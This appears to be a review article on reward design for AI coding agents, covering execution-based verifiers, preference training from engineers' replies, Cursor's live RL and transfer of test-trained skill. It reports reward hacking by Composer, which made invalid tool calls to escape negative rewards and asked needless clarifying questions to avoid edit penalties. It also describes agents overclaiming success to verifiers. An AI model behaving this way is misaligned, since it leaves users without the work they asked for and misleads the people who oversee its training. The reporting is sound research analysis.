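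Once testing ends, the reward stays fixed while the agent uses it to revise and select its work. In 82.3% of output pairs on a set of 50 office tasks, and 80.5% on a broader set of 104 agent tasks, the reward did not reverse the order given by the benchmark's own grader. These figures count ties in the reward's favour, and the system may have seen some of the outputs while building the reward.

The share of tasks that the agent completed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on the office tasks and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the others. Always submitting the revised version raised it further, to 56.0% and 87.5%, so the benefit came from using the checks as feedback rather than from the final selection. The method makes many more model calls than a single attempt, and the researchers didn't compare it with an agent that used the same amount of compute on extra attempts. They also didn't train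 a policy against the reward, so its resistance to optimization is untested, as is that of the Qwen Team's repository evaluator.

### Choosing the check and gathering the evidence

In the interactive judge, the repository evaluator and Reward Engine, a language model decides what to check, and running the software or recalculating a result supplies the evidence. An agent can therefore no longer easily earn reward by claiming that its work succeeded. Jain and colleagues' learned verifier had this weakness because it put too much trust in what an agent wrote about its own fix. When a browser clicks an export button that doesn't work, the check fails even if the agent's summary is confident.

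The policy can still benefit from whatever the language model omits from its checks. If a planner always exports a short list of orders, a page that fails on long lists will receive full reward. Gaps are harder to exploit when the checks are rewritten for each attempt than when the test suite is fixed, but a planner may follow patterns that a policy can learn over thousands of attempts. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, since their attacks on a reward may not reveal a requirement that all three drafting models omitted.

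Execution also settles only questions of fact. It can show that clicking the button produces a file, but not that customers would look for the button in that menu. A model still has to judge that, and the policy may learn to exploit flaws in its judgments. The people who asked for the software can object to things that nobody put on a checklist, so their reactions are valuable even though they are harder to collect.

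### Learning from approval and rejection

Users rarely give a coding assistant a score, but their next message often shows what they thought of its work. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 rollouts in which senior engineers at its company worked with an assistant. A language model then labelled each of the engineers' replies as approving the assistant's previous response, rejecting it, or neither.

The labelling rules keep the engineer's opinion separate from the model's. If the engineer rejects good work, the label is still a rejection, and a second label marks the criticism as unfair. The model must cite the words that support its decision and choose "neutral" when the message is ambiguous. If the owner of the order application ran the new export and pasted the resulting error message, that would count as a rejection. Asking for another column in the export would count as approval, because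 it builds on the work. "Okay, now let's do the login page" would be neutral, since the owner may not have tried the export yet.

Apart from the opening requests, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% were rejections and 3.5% were approvals. Faulty execution, such as code that crashed, caused 56.6% of the rejections. Another 21.1% came from misunderstandings in which the assistant pursued the wrong goal. Tests based on the same misunderstanding would have passed.

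It is less clear whether the labels are accurate. The team reports that rejections made up 60.8% of the replies in failed rollouts and 7.6% in successful ones. But the same language model decided which replies were rejections and which rollouts had failed, so this correlation is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. The team reports no comparison with human labels.

The team expected a stronger policy to exploit a reward model distilled from these labels, though it didn't test this, so it trained on the recorded conversations instead. This leaves the policy no grader to exploit, but it also gives the policy no feedback on anything it does differently from the assistant in the recordings.

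### How the preference training worked

The simplest use of the conversations is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate every response whether the engineer liked it or not. Giving rejected responses less weight helped only when the reduction was small. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, ordinary fine-tuning scored 41.8%. Weighting rejected responses at 0.8 raised the score to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving them out gave 37.2%. The team infers that even rejected responses contain much that is worth learning. The uneven pattern may also reflect variation between training runs.

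Lower weights only make the model imitate a response less. To push it away from rejected work, the team adapted Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples without needing them in pairs. Its version, Span-KTO, treats each approved or rejected response as one span S. It measures how much more likely the span has become under the current policy π than under a frozen copy π_ref:

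$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \big[\log \pi(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big]$$

Here y_t is a token in the response, and each probability depends on the conversation so far. With z as a running average of r over all spans, and leaving out constant weights, training minimizes

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the engineer approved} \\ -\sigma\big(-\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the engineer rejected it} \end{cases}$$

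where σ is the same S-shaped function as in reward-model training and β sets how quickly the loss responds. Suppose β is 0.01, the value that worked best, and a rejected span has an r that is 50 above average. Its loss is −0.38. Lowering r to 50 below average reduces the loss to −0.62, so training makes the rejected response less likely. The curve flattens at both ends, which weakens the push once a response has already moved a long way. The model continues to imitate neutral responses in the ordinary way.

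Span-KTO resolved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and about 55% for the reweighted version. On Aone-bench, the company's internal software engineering benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. On OctoBench, which measures how well an agent follows the instructions of the software it works in, it scored 67.4%, compared with 67.0% for reweighting.

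The comparison somewhat favours the tuned methods, because the team tried different settings of Span-KTO on the same three SWE-bench sets it used for the final results. The team also reported the best checkpoint of each method. Halving β from its best value lowered the average over the three sets from 47.8% to 45.5%, and doubling it lowered the average to 43.8%. Both averages were still above that of ordinary fine-tuning.

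Software tests decide the SWE-bench results, so those results don't show whether engineers would reject the new model's work less often. The closest evidence comes from an agent that graded the models' conduct on SWE-bench Verified. On issues that the models failed to resolve, the Span-KTO model scored 34.5% higher than the fine-tuned one for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication. On resolved issues, the improvements were between 0.5% and 6.8%. Users would plausibly notice less pointless repetition and clearer accounts of failure, but a language model again made the judgement.

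### Training on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses its users' reactions to train its Composer model while people are using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model. It checks the new version on its own benchmarks, then releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

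This speed matters because users react to what the current model does. If Cursor trained for much longer on reactions to an older version, the model could start behaving in ways that nobody had yet judged. The rewards are noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

In a controlled comparison with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor gives no margins of error. An edit that stays in the code isn't necessarily correct. It may take months for anyone to notice that an export times out for the largest customer, but Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour.

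Composer also learned to exploit its training. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because these calls never earned a negative reward, Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. A discarded example doesn't directly train the model, but if valid attempts at a hard task usually earn negative rewards, training makes them less likely, and some of their probability moves to invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

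The other exploit looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for bad edits by making none. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking whether cancelled orders belong in the export is sensible, but the reward kept favouring questions even when Composer should have started work. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward before the share of responses with edits collapsed.

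Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, because real users complain when the model doesn't help. Both of their examples complicate this argument, because the model exploited the way Cursor turned real users' behaviour into numbers, and it was Cursor's monitoring that revealed the missing edits. Their experience partly supports the Qwen Team's worry about optimizing against distilled feedback. It also shows that a developer who watches closely can repair such a reward while training continues.

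Cursor had earlier used live feedback to train Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model mainly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have ignored. Doing less is an improvement for a tool that interrupts people, but in an agent with a job to finish, the same incentive produced the unnecessary questions.

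As tasks get longer, Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours, which would give fewer but clearer reactions, since each would concern a complete piece of work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) leaves training on longer problems to future versions. Cursor still uses tests in training. It says Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, including some built by deleting features from codebases with large test suites.

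## Whether skill trained on tests carries over to untested work

Practice on tested bug fixes might also make a model better at other work, such as handling the order firm's vague request for an export feature. This is called transfer, and it could take three forms. The model might improve on other coding tasks that have tests, such as fixing bugs in an unfamiliar language. It might improve at work outside code, such as planning an experiment or advising a customer. Or its code might improve in ways that its training tests don't measure, such as being easier to maintain or fitting better with the rest of the project.

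To show any of these kinds of carryover, researchers would have to measure the same model before and after training in which tests supplied the only reward. New test suites are enough to measure progress on other coding tasks. For the other kinds, people would have to grade the work without knowing which version of the model produced it, or developers would have to track what happens to the work in real use. Training another copy of the model for the same length of time with a different reward would show whether the test reward caused the change.

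### Other coding tasks with tests

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one base and one instruction-trained, on 12,000 programming problems with a pass/fail test reward. The base model rose from 70.1% to 80.5% on HumanEval and from 64.8% to 67.4% on MBPP. Both benchmarks consist of short exercises, so these gains only show that the skill carried over to fairly similar problems.

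Agents also improve on tasks that differ more from their training tasks. Shum and colleagues' hybrid reward kept its lead on four benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified. *ReTerm* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained for command-line work gained 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 13.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. However, the model's training focuses on recovery, so these gains don't isolate the effect of a test reward.

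Training without any code can also raise coding scores. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, rewarding correct final answers. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. Two other copies learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, and their scores fell to 21.9% and 23.5%. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and output probabilities less than imitation did, which may be why it preserved more of the model's other abilities.

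Li and colleagues found instead that mathematics training lowered coding scores. Their base model's average over the two coding benchmarks fell from 67.5% to 60.6% after training on general mathematics problems, and to 29.6% after training on a number puzzle. After the general mathematics training, the model's score rose 12 points on HumanEval but fell 26 on MBPP. Since the two benchmarks call for similar skills, the model may have lost the ability to answer in the expected format rather than the ability to program.

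Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, help explain the conflict. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time. Training in other domains readily raised scores on HumanEval and MBPP, but raised them much less on the harder LiveCodeBench. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. In a separate comparison, a model trained on mostly hard mathematics scored 73.1% on HumanEval, while one trained on a mixture of difficulties scored 82.3%.

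Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned much of the mathematics, code and science in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning in any of these domains helped bring that knowledge out. If so, a higher HumanEval score after training with test-based rewards is weak evidence that a model has learned a new, transferable skill. Gains on hard repository tasks in unfamiliar languages would be stronger evidence.

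### Work outside code

Li and colleagues also measured how training on code affected performance on mathematics and logic puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. Countdown is a number puzzle, and the last two columns are logic puzzles.

| Starting model | Training on code | MATH500 | Countdown | AIME 2024 | Knights and Knaves | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
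| base | before | 56.4 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| | after | 50.8 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 31.2 |
| instruction-trained | before | 69.0 | 24.4 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| | after | 72.0 | 22.6 | 16.7 | 17.6 | 32.1 |

The instruction-trained model improved on four of the five benchmarks, and the base model got worse on four. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and each model's score there changed by just one problem. Li and colleagues examined the base model's answers and found that training on code had made its output more rigid, which led to formatting errors on other tasks. The base model's 31-point gain on Zebra may also be partly due to formatting, since it only matched the instruction-trained model's starting score.

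Cheng and colleagues found that training models to write programs that pass tests, at least with 3,000 training problems, helped little with logic puzzles, questions about tables, or even "simulation", which mostly means working out what a short program does without running it. Only training on these tasks themselves produced meaningful gains.

Skill may also transfer more easily to code than from it. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to choose the best of several solutions. Training on mathematics made them better at choosing programs, but training on programs barely helped with mathematics. The paper's explanation is that unit tests give a noisier signal than checking a mathematical answer does, and that judging a program involves more considerations.

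More training doesn't necessarily produce more transfer. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a model trained on mathematics had gained 1.74 points on mathematics and lost 0.31 points elsewhere after 100 steps. The gap widened until about 600 steps, when the model had seen all the training data once. Huan and colleagues' model, by contrast, also improved on tasks that need little reasoning. The two studies used different tasks, so their results could differ because of the tasks as well as the training.

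Open-ended conversation is closer to the export request because it has no reference answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of the training questions and the reward separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on sets of 5,000 questions, using the same algorithm each time. They scored its responses either by comparing the final answer with a reference or by using a reward model trained on human preferences. The web questions were mostly about science and technology. The last two columns give the percentage of conversations in which a language model preferred the trained model's reply to a fixed rival's.

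| Training questions | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| mathematics | answer check | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| mathematics | reward model | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| web | answer check | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| web | reward model | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| conversation | reward model | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

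Training with answer checks greatly improved conversation, but training with a reward model on conversational questions improved it much more. Extra checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with answer checks on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on conversation raised HumanEval scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, with a somewhat smaller gain on MBPP.

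These results favour learned rewards for open-ended work, but none of the runs used unit tests. The judge and the reward model may also give higher scores to the same features, such as length, although the advantage on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and formatting. Conversational replies are short, so the experiment can't show how well a reward model would work for an application that takes an agent several hours to build.

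### Code quality that the tests don't measure

No published study seems to have asked people to grade one model's code before and after training on tests alone. In METR's study, maintainers would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests, but they reviewed code from finished models, so their verdicts don't show whether training on tests had made the code better or worse.

Researchers who try to improve one quality of generated code rarely check whether other qualities change. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to make generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 of them measured any quality besides the one targeted for improvement.

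Kadam also compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code. This is encouraging, but stronger models may differ in size and data as well as in their rewards. On SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories, even frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. An export feature with this kind of fault might give the right customer a correct file but also let a stranger download it.

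It isn't clear whether training on tests makes code longer. Kadam cites evidence that GRPO is biased towards longer responses, especially wrong ones, but nobody had studied its effect on code quality directly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, responses got shorter during training on code, but a response includes the model's reasoning as well as its program, so the programs themselves may not have got shorter.

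Poor structure can matter more as a program grows. In SlopCodeBench, another benchmark that Kadam describes, agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs the code became wordier and its structure got worse. Instructions to write good code made the agents' initial code cleaner but didn't slow the decline. Tests on tasks like these might reward maintainability indirectly, because a messy export feature should make the next feature harder to add, so that feature's tests would fail more often. But the failure would come long after the decision that caused it, making the reward even sparser.

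Developers could instead reward quality directly, but policies can game measures of quality too. Kadam found examples of reinforcement learning leading policies to write trivial code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) similarly found that reported progress on security could diverge from results on held-out checks of whether the code was secure and worked, both when agents repeatedly repaired code and when researchers trained the agents.

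### Agents on open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents work that no test suite could grade. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, received the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, and rented GPUs. The original researchers then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers.

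They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, and people fixed only one software bug for them. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their credit unspent.

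AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. One might expect this from training that rewards fixing whatever a checker reports. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Both papers also ran over the nine-page limit, which a simple script could have checked, so the agents' weaknesses weren't confined to things that are hard to test.

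The study used only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Poor agent software could also have caused some of the failures, although a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software had similar problems. The study measured what finished systems could do and did not compare them with earlier versions of the same model. It shows that a system can be strong at engineering and still have poor research judgement, but not which rewards produced either.

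### More code, but not as many releases

Companies can track what happens to AI-written code in use. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling productivity. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI use accounted for a 1.46-fold increase.

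The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. These figures are consistent with the extra code being about as good as before, but more lenient review would also keep the merge rate high even if the code got worse. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written human comments fell from about 39% to 21%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that, in open-source projects, most pull requests written by people and AI together received no explicit review before contributors closed them.

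Reversals are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but they still miss poor structure and unnoticed faults. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. They also found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Models may struggle with the unwritten habits of an old codebase, which would suggest that skill trained on tests carries over only to a limited extent to writing code that fits a project. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain the difference instead.

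*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in major app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

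One explanation is that much of the additional code isn't worth releasing or using. Demirer and colleagues put more weight on human bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and prepare releases. They describe each stage of production with a formula that combines AI-assisted output with human effort, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one can only poorly replace the other. With equal weights (chosen here for illustration), one stage would produce

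$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where X is the output of the previous stage and H is human effort. If both start at 1, doubling X raises Y by only 21%, and no increase in X, however large, can raise it by more than 26% unless people also do more. Releases could therefore lag far behind commits even if all the new code were excellent. New apps may also need time to find users. The study didn't measure software quality directly and leaves out most software that companies build for internal use.

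### What deployed models can't show

None of this field evidence can isolate the effect of test rewards, because developers train deployed models on mixtures that they rarely disclose in full. Yin and colleagues note that production pipelines often combine checkable rewards with reward models. DeepSeek-AI did so for the final R1, and Cursor trains on both tests and users' reactions. If a Claude model plans an experiment badly, the cause could be too much training on tests, a poor learned reward, or something missing from pretraining. Its engineering skill could also come from test rewards, learned rewards, or pretraining. The company that He and colleagues studied didn't even record which models its developers used.

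An optimist can argue that fixing tested bugs teaches general habits. To pass the tests, an agent has to find relevant information, form and test a hypothesis, and recover from mistakes, all of which would also help with the export feature. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study showed much of this ability when they repaired failing machines and ran long series of experiments. Huan and colleagues' results show that a narrow reward can improve many abilities.

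A sceptic can reply that such training teaches a model to satisfy checks, and that some of the apparent transfer is better formatting or knowledge the model already had. On this view, the agent will keep improving at tasks where it can tell that a test has failed, but not at deciding what to build or recognising when a plan is bad. The plateau in conversation that Yin and colleagues reported fits this view, as does the way the research agents answered criticism with caveats. Bad habits might transfer too, though Golechha and colleagues found only low rates of wider misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat on tests.

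The optimist and the sceptic would expect different results from longer training. Researchers could keep training one model on tests alone and, at regular intervals, have project owners grade its answers to vague requests without knowing which version produced them. The optimist would expect the owners' grades to keep rising along with the pass rate on new tests, while the sceptic would expect the grades to level off or fall even as that pass rate continued to rise.
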